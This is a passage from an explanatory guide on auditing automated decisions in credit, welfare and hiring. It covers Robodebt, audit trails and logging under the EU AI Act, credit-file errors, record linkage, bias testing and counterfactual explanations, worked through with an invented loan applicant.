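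In September 2019 the government's most senior legal adviser, the Solicitor-General, advised that averaged tax data could not establish a debt without further evidence that the person's income had been steady. In November the government stopped relying solely on averages. The Royal Commission later called the scheme "neither fair nor legal". It found that the debt notices had not explained how the department calculated the debts, and that it was unreasonable to make people prove what they had earned years before. It also described dishonesty and collusion to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis.

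The government cancelled or refunded the averaged debts. It paid about A$112 million under a first settlement and will pay a further A$475 million under the one the court approved in June 2026. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, fixed payments are expected between October 2026 and March 2027, while individually assessed claims will take until at least mid-2028.

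An older practice, "income apportionment", produced even more debts. According to the University of Sydney's *The ghost of Robodebt* (2025), the government used it to calculate more than 5.3 million welfare debts from the early 1990s until 2020. It relied on people's own payslips, which are much better evidence than annual tax totals. But if the pay period did not line up with the benefit fortnight, officials spread the pay over both periods, which assigned earnings to days the person had not worked. In an internal sample of these debts, 64% of people had been charged too much and 29% too little.

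### Replaying a decision

A reviewer can look for faults like these by replaying the case, which means running it again with the same data and the same version of the system to see whether the same result appears. This requires an audit trail, the stored record of the data, versions, steps and people behind one decision. The ICO wants organisations to use systems that can produce one, showing the key decision points and the factors that the system considered at each. For the invented lender, the audit trail would have to hold:

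- **Raw records:** the employer's statement of 28,800 euros, her start date, her loan repayments, her payment history and any bought-in score, all as they stood on the day of the decision
- **Time stamps:** when each record arrived and when the system made its decision, so that the reviewer can tell whether late repayment details were available
- **Code and model versions:** the scoring formula, the program that divided by twelve, and any settings that change over time, such as the average that fills a gap
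- **Feature values:** 2,400 euros, 35 per cent, two missed payments and 24 months, with a mark on any value that the software estimated
- **Score and threshold:** 282 and 320
- **Later human changes:** who changed a value or the outcome, when and why

For systems that learn from data, the appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping* also recommends unique identifiers for the training data and for each run of the process that built the model. Without them, an organisation may know that it used "version 7" to refuse the applicant but be unable to find or rebuild that version.

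The reviewer should replay the decision one stage at a time, first running the old transformation code on the raw records and comparing each feature with the stored value. If a feature such as income differs, either the records or the code is not what the system used. If every feature matches but the score does not, the reviewer should look at the model. If the score matches but the outcome does not, someone may have changed the threshold or overridden the result.

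Using the current version of the software instead can mislead the reviewer. If a programmer has since corrected the division, the current version calculates an income of 3,200 euros and approves the loan. The reviewer would need the old version to reproduce the refusal and see why the lender refused the loan.

An exact match does not show that the decision was right. The old software will give this applicant 282 points every time the reviewer runs it, and Robodebt's software would have reproduced its wrong debts just as reliably. The Ombudsman made this kind of mistake in 2017 when he accepted that the system followed its rules and did not question whether the rules were lawful. After the replay, the reviewer has to calculate the important features independently and compare them with what they are supposed to measure. For the loan, that means finding the start date, dividing 28,800 by nine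 and checking the result against a recent payslip.

### What Article 12 requires in a log

Once the AI Act's postponed high-risk duties apply, Article 12 will require high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, these logs must help identify situations in which the system may pose a risk or has changed substantially, help the provider monitor the system after selling it, and help the deploying organisation monitor the system's operation.

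The article lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input led to a match and who verified the result. Providers of systems for credit, benefits or hiring therefore have to work out which events are relevant.

A log that recorded the time, the model version, a score of 282 and a refusal might therefore comply. A regulator could reasonably ask for more, because the article requires a level of traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose" of the system. Even a fuller log might not show the lender's mistake. If a separate payroll program divided the income by twelve before passing it on, the scoring system would log an input of 2,400 euros without recording where that figure came from.

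Logs can also leave out much of what people did. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that records of inputs, outputs, versions and errors are not enough when people and software make decisions together, because many failures come from unclear roles and weak oversight. It proposes also recording when authority passes between them, at which points a person checks the system, and who is responsible for the final decision. These records would show whether a loan officer opened the payslips before confirming the refusal, but not whether the officer thought about them. The paper illustrates the proposal with an invented hiring process and one public court case, so it is still unclear how well organisations could keep such records at scale.

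### The four items in the Dun & Bradstreet case

In an Austrian dispute, a court-appointed expert listed the minimum information needed to check a credit score. A mobile phone company had refused a woman, called CK in the court papers, a contract costing 10 euros a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her not creditworthy in an automated assessment. The agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", but argued that trade secrecy protected the rest.

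According to paragraph 24 of the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the expert thought that the agency had to provide at least:

1. the personal data that it had processed to form each factor, such as date of birth, address and sex
2. the mathematical formula behind the score
3. the specific value that it had assigned to CK for each factor
4. the exact intervals within which different data receive the same value

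With these four items, someone could recalculate the score by hand. At the invented lender, the third item would be the 120, −70, −80 and 12 points, and the fourth would reveal any income bands. The applicant could spot the wrong division at once if the lender took the first item to include the 28,800 euros and the period of work. But if it disclosed only the 2,400 euros used in the formula, every number would add up and the mistake would stay hidden.

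The expert also wanted the agency to supply a list of scores from the six months before and the six months after CK's, all calculated by the same rule, to test whether the disclosed information was true. There was reason to doubt it, because the score disclosed to CK showed very good credit standing, whereas the actual assessment had treated her as unable to afford 10 euros a month. Recalculating the disclosed score would not have explained the refusal. A list of other people's scores raises privacy problems, and the Court of Justice went on to rule on how much of this information CK herself could demand.

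### When a reviewer cannot reconstruct the decision

Trade secrecy makes reconstruction hardest for a reviewer at a company that bought the score from a supplier. The reviewer can ask the supplier to replay the case but has to trust the answer. In the Dun & Bradstreet case, the Vienna court asked whether a company could show secret information only to an authority or a court, which would check it on the applicant's behalf. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) went further for government systems, recommending that their business rules and algorithms be available to independent experts and that a public body have the power to audit them. The Australian government accepted all 56 recommendations, some only in principle, and promised a consistent legal framework for automated decisions.

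Missing data are harder to deal with, because no court can order an organisation to produce data it no longer has. Many databases keep only the latest value, so a new address replaces the one the system used. Data protection law also limits how long organisations may keep personal data, so they have to choose a retention period that still gives people time to challenge a decision.

When evidence is missing, either the agency or the recipient has to bear the consequences. Australia's apportionment debts were 19 years old on average when the Federal Court considered how to recalculate them. According to the University of Sydney, the two judges in the majority suggested that the burden of proof could shift to recipients if a decision-maker found that they had under-reported income, even by accident. The dissenting judge thought it wrong to recover money without real evidence of a debt. The dissent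 seems fairer where the agency chose the faulty method and the recipient had no reason to keep payslips for two decades. The majority's approach is easier to defend where the recipient's own reports caused the gap in the evidence.

Some systems can give different results for the same file. Suppose the lender uses a language model, whose output is partly random, to read employment contracts. On some runs it finds the April start date and the applicant scores 339.5. On others it misses the date, the software divides by twelve and she scores 282. Saving the model version and the random settings can make a replay more reliable, although small differences between computers may still change the output.

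A single replay is weak evidence about such a system. If it approves this applicant on 30% of runs, five replays will all end in refusal about one time in six, since 0.7⁵ is roughly 0.17. The reviewer would need nine runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one approval. Repeated runs can show that the outcome was partly random, but they cannot recover what the model extracted on the day of the refusal. The reviewer can learn that only if the lender saved the model's original output, including the start date it extracted or its failure to find one.

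## Checking the data and the system's operation

A replay uses the stored records without checking them, so it reproduces any mistake in them. Suppose the lender had the income right after all, and the applicant has earned 2,400 euros a month all year. Her file still lists two missed payments, but one of them belongs to another woman with the same name. Without that missed payment, her score would be 300 + 120 − 70 − 40 + 12 = 322, and the lender would approve the loan.

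The lender's software worked as designed, so the reviewer can find the mistake only by comparing the file with evidence from outside the system.

### What can be wrong with a record

Records can be faulty in several ways, and each needs its own check:

- Accuracy means that the recorded value matches the facts. The reviewer compares the 2,400 euros with a payslip or with the payments into the applicant's bank account.
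- Completeness means that the file contains everything the decision depends on. The reviewer looks for gaps, such as a month without any bank transactions, and asks the applicant what is missing.
- Timeliness means that the value was still true on the day of the decision. The reviewer compares the two dates, because a loan that the applicant paid off three weeks earlier may still count towards her debt ratio.
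- Correct linkage means that the record belongs to this person. The reviewer compares details that two people with the same name are unlikely to share, such as date of birth, account number and former addresses.
- Relevance means that the record has a bearing on what the organisation wants to know. A payment that failed because the bank's own system was down says little about whether the applicant will repay a loan.

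The stray missed payment passes every check except linkage. Somebody did miss it recently, and missed payments help predict whether a person will repay. If the lender got the entry from the credit bureau, asking the bureau to confirm it would not help. The reviewer has to ask the company that reported the missed payment for the date of birth and account number on the original contract.

The corrected score is only two points above the threshold, so the reviewer should check the other inputs too. If the applicant's debt ratio turned out to be 37 per cent instead of 35, she would have 318 points and the lender would still refuse.

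### The legal duties

Article 5 of the GDPR requires personal data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date. Organisations must take "every reasonable step" to correct or erase inaccurate data without delay. The UK version, which the ICO reproduces in its guidance, has the same wording. Article 16 also lets people demand corrections to their data, as the Irish Data Protection Commission's *Case Studies Accuracy* explains.

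Whether data are accurate depends on what they are for. The address of a flat that the applicant left last year is accurate in a list of her former addresses but not as her current address. The Court of Justice of the European Union judged accuracy by purpose in 2025, in a case about correcting a person's recorded gender. The ICO doesn't expect data to be perfectly up to date at all times, according to the law firm Bird & Bird's *ICO's third consultation on generative AI*. But a month-old loan balance that may be good enough for a marketing list may be too old for a credit decision that depends on two points.

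UK law also covers figures that are correct but misleading. The Data Protection Act 2018 defines inaccurate data as "incorrect or misleading as to any matter of fact", according to Digital Health and Care Wales' *Data Accuracy*. An applicant could use that definition to challenge an income figure that spreads nine months' pay over twelve, even though the annual total is correct.

The data requirements in the EU AI Act mostly concern the records of people other than the person the decision is about. Article 10 covers the data sets that a provider uses to train, validate and test a high-risk system. These data sets must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the system's intended purpose. The provider must also have suitable practices for handling the data's origin and preparation, the assumptions about what the data measure, possible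 biases, and gaps. If the system does not learn from data, these rules apply only to the test data.

Article 10 would therefore do little for the refused applicant. A provider could meet it with a training set of 100,000 old loans in which a few hundred missed payments are linked to the wrong people. Her own file comes under Article 5 of the GDPR and, for high-risk systems, the input data rule in Article 26 of the AI Act. Article 10 matters more if such errors are common in the training data. Many reliable borrowers would then have missed payments on record that weren't theirs, and the model would underestimate how strongly a real missed payment indicates risk.

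### How often real records are wrong

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) carried out the most thorough measurement of errors in credit files more than a decade ago. Its *Report to Congress Under Section 319* (2015) describes how researchers spoke by telephone with 1,001 consumers and went through each person's three national credit reports. Participants disputed any error that could affect their credit score, and the company behind the widely used FICO score recalculated their scores after the credit bureaus had responded.

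In that study, 26% of participants found at least one potentially important error, and 21% got at least one report changed. Scores changed for 13% as a result, and 5% moved into a better risk tier, where they might have got a cheaper loan. A common complaint was that an item belonged to someone else, which accounted for about 35% of the allegations about credit accounts and more than 80% of the disputes over debts in collection.

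In the 21% figure, an error counts only if a bureau agreed to change something. Another 56 people disputed entries and got no change. A year later, the researchers interviewed 121 participants with unresolved disputes. Of these, 31% now accepted that the bureau had been right, while almost 70% still thought at least one entry was wrong. The sample matched the national spread of credit scores, but few people accepted the invitation, with rates of 2.2% in the lowest score band and 6.7% in one of the highest.

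Newer figures are higher but are weaker evidence. In Consumer Reports' *Credit Checkup* (2024), 44% of respondents who had checked their credit reports said they had found an error, 34% in personal information and 27% in information about debts. These are the respondents' own judgements, and some errors, such as a misspelt street name, may not affect a score. The CFPB (2025) received almost 4.8 million complaints about credit and consumer reporting between January 2024 and June 2025. Complaints are also a poor measure of errors, because people may not report the errors they find and some complaints may be mistaken.

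Missing entries can be more common than false ones. Stewart and Lageson compared the official state criminal records of 101 people with private background checks of the kind employers and landlords buy. According to Maryland Today's *Study Shows Background Checks Don't Always Check Out*, the private checks listed at least one charge that was not on the official record for more than half of the participants, and omitted at least one real charge for about 90%. Reviews that applicants request will rarely correct missing charges, because applicants have no reason to report them.

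A second source is weaker confirmation than it seems. Smith, Harvey and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Errors in Big Data*, compared data from two large US property data companies, ATTOM and Cotality, with official records of about 153,000 home sales in Cook County, Illinois, from 2018 to 2021. Each company's data had no match for between 12% and 15% of the official sales. Among the matched sales, 1–2% had a price wrong by more than 5%, often by hundreds of thousands of dollars. The most common wrong price was exactly two-thirds of the real one, probably because the companies calculated it from local transfer taxes using the wrong rate.

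Cotality also had the wrong price for about three-quarters of the sales that ATTOM had wrong, and in 99.8% of those cases both companies gave the same wrong price. A regulator had ordered Cotality to share data with ATTOM, which may explain the overlap. A reviewer who compared the two companies' prices would therefore have missed most of ATTOM's errors. The reviewer needs a source that recorded the fact independently, such as the deed for a house or the lender's own ledger for a loan.

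### Whose record is it?

Linkage deserves extra attention because a wrongly linked record can look correct. US credit bureaus call a file that contains another person's data a "mixed file", and the advocacy group NCLC (2026) lists mixed files among the main faults in credit reports. They arise partly from how bureaus match records. The FTC explains that Social Security numbers are often missing or mistyped, so bureaus will accept a record with a different number if the other details match closely enough. This prevents a typing error from splitting one person's history in two, but it also lets in records from a relative with a similar name at the same address.

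Companies that match records often report their match rate, the share of records for which they found a link. In *Match Rate Is Not Match Quality*, Konitzer and Rothschild (2026) tested whether the links were right. They used data from 2019–20, when two companies linked US voter records to mobile phones for a survey firm. They compared the age bracket and gender on each voter record with what the phone's user had said in a survey. One company had labelled some of its links as pointing to an individual and not just a household. Age bracket and gender both agreed in only 23.6% of those links.

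Some wrong links will agree on both traits by chance. Konitzer and Rothschild assume that correct links always agree and wrong links agree 10% of the time. If p is the share of correct links, then p + 0.1 × (1 − p) = 0.236, which makes p about 0.15. On these assumptions, roughly 85% of the links pointed to the wrong person. The other company had linked 65% of the voter records, and its links did no better in a small sample of 119.

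A credit bureau should do far better than this, since it usually has more identifying details and a wrong link does more harm than a misdirected survey. But a bureau that advertises a high match rate should still be able to say how many of its links it has checked against a date of birth or a document, and how many of those were wrong.

A reviewer with one file can best check it by comparing identifiers, though this is tedious. Ren, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?*, gave three experienced loan reviewers packages of real financial documents in which software had replaced the holder's identity. All 14 of the reviewers' concerns that identified an actual edit were based on mismatched identifiers, such as two different account numbers in one statement. None of their concerns about a document's appearance identified a real edit. They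 noticed 9 of 23 mismatches within a document, but only 5 of 78 that could be found only by comparing documents. These rates are weak evidence because the study is tiny and several of its authors work with a company in this field. Still, software can easily compare account numbers across a whole file and leave the reviewer to judge the differences.

### Does the live system match its description?

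A system can be faulty even when its input data is correct. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) cites a UK government survey in which 84% of organisations using AI said they check its outputs. Someone who checks outputs one at a time may catch an absurd result but will probably miss an error that lowers everyone's score by 25 points.

An auditor starts by finding out which version is running. A digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the program file, shows whether anyone has changed the file since the organisation approved it. The auditor then recodes the documented formula independently, runs it on the stored features from a random sample of recent decisions and compares the results with the live scores. If a fault affects 1% of decisions, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one affected decision, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05.

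Random samples often miss faults that occur only in rare situations, so the auditor also submits invented applicants. Under the lender's 60-month cap, a test applicant with 100 months at an address should get 30 points for that time, and 50 points would mean the live system has no cap. Other useful test files have an empty field, a negative number or a score of exactly 320.

A model that learned from data may have no formula anyone can write out. The auditor can still compare the live model with a saved copy of the approved one and test specific claims about how the live model works. If the documentation says the model does not use postcodes, changing only the postcode should never change the score. The test has to cover many files, since a model may use the postcode only in combination with other inputs.

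### Do the scores predict what they should?

Even a system that matches its description may predict badly. To test its predictions, an auditor needs to know what risk each score represents. Suppose the lender says that 5% of borrowers with 320 to 339 points default within a year. Among 2,000 such borrowers, the auditor would expect about 100 defaults. If there were 180, the scores would be badly calibrated, meaning that the real risk differs from the stated risk.

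A badly calibrated score can still rank people correctly by risk. The area under the curve (AUC) is a common measure of this ranking. For a credit score, it is the probability that a randomly chosen borrower who defaulted had a lower score than a randomly chosen one who repaid. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The lender could correct poor calibration by changing the stated risks or the threshold, but no threshold would make a score with an AUC near 0.5 useful.

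This evidence leaves out refused applicants. Nobody with 282 points got a loan, so the lender has no repayment records to test its refusals against. It could approve a small random share of people below the threshold and see whether they repay, which costs money. It could also find out how refused applicants repaid loans from other lenders, though those lenders may have chosen the safer ones. Without such a check, a lender can't show that the people it refused would have defaulted, even if those it approved mostly repaid.

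The outcomes also have to be right. Bird & Bird points out that lawyers and engineers use "accuracy" differently. In data protection law, it concerns whether personal data are correct, while statistical accuracy compares a system's outputs with correctly labelled test data. Labels matter for both, and the ICO's *Statistical accuracy*, a checklist now under review, warns that nobody can rely on accuracy figures from wrongly labelled data. If the other woman's missed payment had led to a default that the bureau also recorded against the applicant, the lender would count a reliable borrower as a bad one. Its model might then look accurate for giving the applicant a low score.

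### Errors in different groups

Overall accuracy can hide poor results for a small group. Suppose the lender approves 90% of the long-term residents who would repay, but only 75% of the recent immigrants who would. If one applicant in fifty is a recent immigrant, the combined rate will still be close to 90%. An auditor therefore calculates, for each relevant group, how often the lender refuses people who would repay and how often it approves people who would default.

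When one group defaults more often than another, an imperfect score generally can't have both error rates equal across the groups and also have the same number of points mean the same risk in each group. The organisation has to choose which kind of equality to aim for, and the auditor should ask for that choice and the reasons for it in writing.

Small groups also give uncertain results. If an auditor finds 10 errors among 100 people, the true error rate could plausibly be from about 6% to 17%. With 1,000 errors among 10,000 people, the range is 9.4% to 10.6%. An organisation that reports "no significant difference" for a group of 40 applicants may have too few cases to detect one.

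Many organisations don't record ethnicity or health, so they can't calculate these rates directly. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added Article 4a to the AI Act in July 2026 to address this problem. The article lets providers and deploying organisations use sensitive data to detect and correct bias if this is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must restrict access to the data, must not pass them on, and must delete them once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. The earlier rule covered only providers of high-risk systems. The new article allows deploying organisations to use sensitive data this way but doesn't require it, so a lender can still choose not to check for bias.

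### When performance drifts

A system that passed every test last year may fail this year. The applicants may change, or the same features may change in meaning, for example when interest rates rise and a debt ratio of 35 per cent becomes harder to bear. The quality of the data can change too. In the property study, the share of ATTOM's matched sales with a wrong price was 0.74% in 2019, 3.70% in 2020 and 0.16% in 2021. If Smith and colleagues had checked only one of those years, they would have got a very different impression of the data's quality.

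Defaults take months or years to appear, so lenders also watch the scores themselves. A common measure is the population stability index. The analyst divides the scores into bands and, for each band, multiplies the change in its share of applicants by the natural logarithm of the new share divided by the old one. The index is the sum of these results. Suppose 25% of applicants had scores below 300 when the lender tested its model, 50% had 300 to 339, and 25% had 340 or more. The shares are now 40%, 45% and 15%. The index is

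0.15 × ln(0.40/0.25) − 0.05 × ln(0.45/0.50) − 0.10 × ln(0.15/0.25) ≈ 0.13

A rule of thumb in the credit industry is that a value below 0.1 is stable and one above 0.25 requires action, so 0.13 is a reason to look further. The cause may be harmless, such as an advertising campaign that attracted younger applicants. The index can also stay at zero while the model gets worse, because it does not measure whether people repay.

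Under the AI Act, providers of high-risk systems will have to monitor them after sale. The amending regulation requires the European Commission to publish guidance on monitoring plans, including a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027, three months before the duties start for systems used in credit, benefits and hiring.

### What one file can show

A reviewer with one case file can settle some of these questions for the person concerned, but others need many cases.

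| Question | What one file can show | What many cases can show |
|---|---|---|
| Are the records correct? | Whether this person's records match the original documents | How often the source is wrong |
| Do they belong to this person? | Whether the identifiers agree | How often the matching process links the wrong people |
| Does the live system match its description? | Whether it did so for this file | Whether it does so generally, including in rare situations |
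| Do the scores predict the outcome? | Almost nothing | Calibration and AUC |
| Are some groups worse off? | Almost nothing | Approval and error rates for each group |
| Has performance drifted? | Almost nothing | Changes in scores, data errors and outcomes over time |
| Did a protected trait change the result? | Whether changing the trait in this file changes the outcome | How often this happens, and to whom |

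The loan reviewer could thus find the false missed payment and overturn the refusal without any statistics. But if the lender's scores had stopped predicting defaults two years ago, the reviewer could read the whole file without noticing.

### Paired tests for unequal treatment

A paired test checks whether a system treats people differently because of a protected trait such as sex, ethnicity or age. The tester makes two copies of an application, changes the trait in one, submits both and compares the results. If the form doesn't ask about the trait, the tester changes a stand-in for it, such as the first name or membership of a women's football club.

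Researchers have long used this method on employers by sending out pairs of invented CVs. Human recruiters are inconsistent, so one pair proves little. Suppose both applicants get the same answer in 950 of 1,000 pairs, while the man does better in 40 and the woman in 10. If sex made no difference, the 50 unequal pairs should split about evenly, and a split at least this uneven would happen by chance about once in 40,000 tries.

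If the software always gives the same file the same score, a single pair of files that differ in one detail can show that the detail affected the decision. For example, if changing only the first name turns a refusal into an approval, the name made the difference in that file. The tester needs more pairs only to find out how often this happens.

The invented lender would pass a simple version of the test, because its formula contains no protected trait. But months at the current address could stand in for one, since someone who has just moved to the country can't have many. An applicant with 305 points and 24 months at her address would have 323 points and get the loan if she had lived there for 60 months. Whether this is unlawful depends partly on how well the lender can justify the criterion. The lender has an argument if frequent movers do default more, but a very weak one if nobody has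 checked whether they do.

### An audit of individual hiring decisions

Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, applied the paired test to every decision of a simulated hiring system. The study responds to a weakness in the audits that employers already carry out, which compare groups and so cannot identify which rejected applicants the system treated unfairly. New York City, for example, requires annual bias audits that report selection rates and impact ratios. An impact ratio is the selection rate of a disadvantaged group divided by that of the most favoured group. Under a US rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 suggests discrimination.

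Barach's method sorts the inputs into qualifications and protected traits, including close proxies for them. It sets the protected traits to the values of the favoured group, keeps the qualifications the same and recalculates the score. The difference between the two scores is the effect of the protected traits on that person's score. If the outcome also changes, the method flags the decision, and a person who was rejected but would have advanced counts as harmed.

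Barach trained and audited simple models on two public data sets, neither of which contains real hiring data. The main one, Adult, contains US census records, and an income above $50,000 stood in for "advance to the next round". Education, weekly hours and type of employer counted as qualifications, and sex, race and being 40 or over as protected traits. The other, COMPAS, contains risk assessments of criminal defendants. The models received the protected traits as inputs and could base decisions on them directly, whereas an employer would probably leave sex and race out. That makes the bias easier to find than it would be in practice.

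The Adult model advanced 12.8% of the 14,653 people in the test data. The impact ratio was 0.078 for women and 0.386 for non-white people, both far below 0.8. Resetting the protected traits changed 8.0% of the decisions, but only about 132 decisions, 0.9% of the total, had harmed the person. In the worst-looking case that Barach describes, the reset raised a woman's score from 28.1 to 66.3, enough to advance.

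The other 7.1%, then, were people who advanced but would have been rejected after the reset. They make up more than half of everyone who advanced. Men also gained an average of 7.5 points from their protected traits. Setting a man's sex to male changes nothing, so the gain must come from another trait, probably age, because older people in the census data tend to earn more. An auditor who resets several traits together can't tell from the total which one was responsible, so it is better to change them one at a time before changing them together.

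Barach reports that ranking decisions by the size of the score change identified the flagged ones with an AUC of 0.963, against 0.672 for selecting members of disadvantaged groups. This is less impressive than it sounds, because Barach defined a biased decision as one that changes in this test. The same applies to the saving in reviewers' time, where reading the top 5% of the ranking would find 55% of the harmed people, against 6% when selecting by group. The test has already identified every harmed person by its own definition, so a reviewer could skip the ranking and read those 132 files.

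An earlier version of the study's method measured how much of a score came from protected traits. It did worse than chance at finding changed decisions, with an AUC of 0.265, because a trait can account for most of the score of someone far below the threshold without affecting the outcome, while a few points can decide the case of someone close to it. An auditor, in hiring or in other fields, therefore has to look at the distance to the threshold as well as the size of the effect.

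Barach also tried changing every flagged decision to its counterfactual outcome. The impact ratio rose to 0.449 for women and 0.582 for non-white people, and from 0.645 to 0.703 on COMPAS, but all three remained below 0.8. On Adult, much of the correction would come from rejecting people who had advanced, and by the study's figures the share who advance would fall from 12.8% to about 6.6%. Barach recommends the method only for selecting cases for human review, which seems right.

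### Traits that travel together

The ratios stayed low because changing a protected trait leaves everything associated with it unchanged. This is the main objection to paired tests. If a tester changes "female" to "male" on a CV, the years of part-time work remain. A system that penalises part-time work will treat both copies alike and pass the test, but still reject more women than men. In Barach's data, education and weekly hours accounted for part of the disparity in this way.

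Barach replies that the test checks only whether this system's own use of the listed traits changed this decision, which requires access to the system but no theory of how sex affects careers. This reply works for positive results, because if the outcome changes when only the sex changes, the employer can't blame part-time work. It works poorly for negative results, because a system can pass the test and still disadvantage women through unlisted inputs.

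The tester could change the associated traits too, for example by raising the weekly hours when changing the sex. This catches more, but someone has to decide which traits are stand-ins for sex and which are real qualifications. Working hours could be either, depending on the job. A tester who changes everything that differs on average between men and women ends up comparing two people with different careers, and a difference in their scores may be justified.

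In a more ambitious approach, known as counterfactual fairness, the tester estimates what the woman's whole file, including education and hours, would have looked like if she had been a man. This requires a causal model of how sex affects each of these details. Experts can reasonably disagree about such a model, and the conclusion about the hiring system may depend on which model the tester uses.

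Combining paired tests with group statistics is more practical for most audits. If few immigrants get loans and changing an applicant's nationality never alters a decision, the gap must come from other inputs or from differences in who applies. The auditor can then remove or equalise the inputs one at a time across many files to see which produce the gap. If months at the address account for most of it, the lender has to show that this input predicts repayment well enough to justify its effect.

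## How a counterfactual is computed

In a paired test, the auditor decides in advance what to change. But a refused applicant wants to know what change to her file would have got her the loan, and finding that change requires a search. Most later methods build on Wachter and colleagues' formulation of this search.

They wanted explanations to help people understand a decision, give them grounds to contest it, and show them what to change to get a better result. They argued that none of this requires the person to understand the model's internal logic, so a lender can explain a refusal without opening the "black box". Their claim is about what the applicant has to be told. Calculating the explanation can still require considerable access to the model, as their method did.

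### The objective and the distance

For each candidate file x′, the method calculates

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

and looks for the file with the lowest total. The symbols mean:

- x: the applicant's actual file
- x′: a changed version of that file
- f(x′): the score that the model gives the changed file
- y′: the target score, which is 320 at the invented lender
- d(x, x′): the distance between the two files, a measure of how much has changed
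- λ (lambda): the weight on reaching the target, compared with keeping the change small

To get the distance, Wachter and colleagues divide the change in each input by that input's typical spread in the data, then add up the results:

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

Here k stands for each input in turn, and MAD is the median absolute deviation. Suppose five applicants earn 1,800, 2,200, 2,600, 3,200 and 9,000 euros. The median is 2,600, and the incomes differ from it by 800, 400, 0, 600 and 6,400. The median of those differences, the MAD, is 600, so a rise of 600 euros counts as a distance of 1. The standard deviation, a more common measure of spread, is about 2,660 because of the one high earner.

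Without this scaling, the answer would depend on the units. A rise of 760 euros in income would count as a change of 760, far larger than one missed payment. If the lender recorded income in thousands of euros, the same rise would count as 0.76, smaller than one missed payment.

Scaling makes the numbers comparable, but it doesn't show how hard each change is for the applicant. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) treats the choice of distance as a key challenge, because the scales of different features rarely correspond meaningfully. The formula also fails if more than half of the lender's applicants have no missed payments. The median absolute deviation for that input is then zero, so someone has to choose a substitute to divide by.

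### The loan case

Take the applicant's original file and assume that every figure in it is correct. She has 282 points and is 38 short. Suppose the typical spreads are one missed payment, 600 euros of income and 10 percentage points of debt ratio. Changing one input at a time gives these results:

| Change | New value | Points gained | New score | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One missed payment fewer | 1 | 40 | 322 | 1.0 |
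| 760 euros more income | 3,160 euros | 38 | 320 | 1.27 |
| Debt ratio 19 points lower | 16 per cent | 38 | 320 | 1.9 |
| As long as possible at the address | 60 months or more | 18 | 300 | Never enough |

The nearest counterfactual is one fewer missed payment. The applicant can't act on it, since both missed payments are in the past. The ranking depends on the assumed spreads. If the lender had used half a missed payment as the typical spread, that change would have a distance of 2.0 and rank last of the three that work.

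This answer is more useful to a reviewer. Wachter and colleagues suggest using counterfactuals to help check the data for errors, which is one reason they let each input change independently. A wrong entry in the payment history doesn't change the income figure, whereas a real pay rise would also lower the debt ratio. For this applicant, the reviewer would start with the payment history. This order is only a rough guide, because how much a value varies among applicants is weak evidence of how often a credit bureau gets it wrong.

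How the distance combines the scaled changes also affects the answer. If the lender squared each scaled change before adding, the smallest change that gains 38 points without altering the address would involve three inputs: 0.52 fewer missed payments, 236 euros more income and a debt ratio 2.6 points lower. Adding the scaled changes without squaring them tends to concentrate the change in a few inputs. Here, missed payments change first because one unit of distance in that input adds 40 points, compared with 30 for income and 20 for the debt ratio.

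The weight λ has to be large enough for the search to reach the target. With λ at 0.0001, the loss is 0.0001 × 38², or about 0.14, for the unchanged file and just over 1 for the file with a missed payment removed. The search would return the unchanged file, which explains nothing. With λ at 0.01, the loss is 14.44 for the unchanged file and 0.01 × 2² + 1 = 1.04 with the missed payment removed. Wachter and colleagues therefore repeat the search with larger and larger values of λ until the score is close enough to the target.

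The squared term penalises a score above the target as much as one below it. Removing a missed payment gives 322 points, two more than necessary. With a very large λ, the search would also cut the applicant's income by about 40 euros to remove those two points.

### The first demonstrations

Wachter and colleagues tried the method on their small law school network, asking what would have to change for five students to get an average predicted grade. When they used unscaled squared distances and allowed only the two valid codes for race, the answers included impossible previous grade averages, such as −1.6 and 8.4. With the scaled distance, the grade averages stayed the same and the entrance exam scores changed.

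The counterfactuals for the two Black students also changed their race to white. Those for the three white students did not change race, although the same model had predicted their grades. So a counterfactual that does not change race is not evidence that the model ignores race.

A second network estimated the risk of diabetes for women of Pima heritage from eight inputs. The researchers kept every value within the range found in the training data. In one counterfactual, a woman's risk score would have been 0.51 if her insulin level two hours into a test had been 154.3. Both demonstrations showed that a computer could find short counterfactuals for small networks, but neither tested whether a student or patient could use them.

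### Several answers, within limits

Wachter and colleagues started each search from several random files and kept the best result. They noted that the other results could serve as alternatives, but their formula did not require the alternatives to differ from one another. *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal, Sharma and Tan, 2019) introduced DiCE, a method that searches for a set of counterfactuals at once and rewards variety among them.

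For a set of two answers, the reward is 1 − 1/(1 + D)², where D is the distance between them. Two identical answers get 0. With the loan distances above, "760 euros more" and "780 euros more" get 0.06, while "760 euros more" and "one missed payment fewer" get 0.91. *Diversified and Perceptible Counterfactual Examples Leveraging Expert Knowledge* (2026) still starts from DiCE's definition.

DiCE also removes the penalty for overshooting: the penalty falls to zero once the model's estimated probability of approval reaches about 73%, which leaves a margin above the usual threshold of 50%. Users can limit the range of each input or name the inputs that may change. If the lender rules out changes to the payment history, 760 euros more income becomes the nearest single change. Mothilal and colleagues found that DiCE gave more varied answers than earlier methods on four data sets, including one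 on loans, but they measured variety with formulas and did not ask refused applicants whether the extra answers were useful.

### Staying close to real cases

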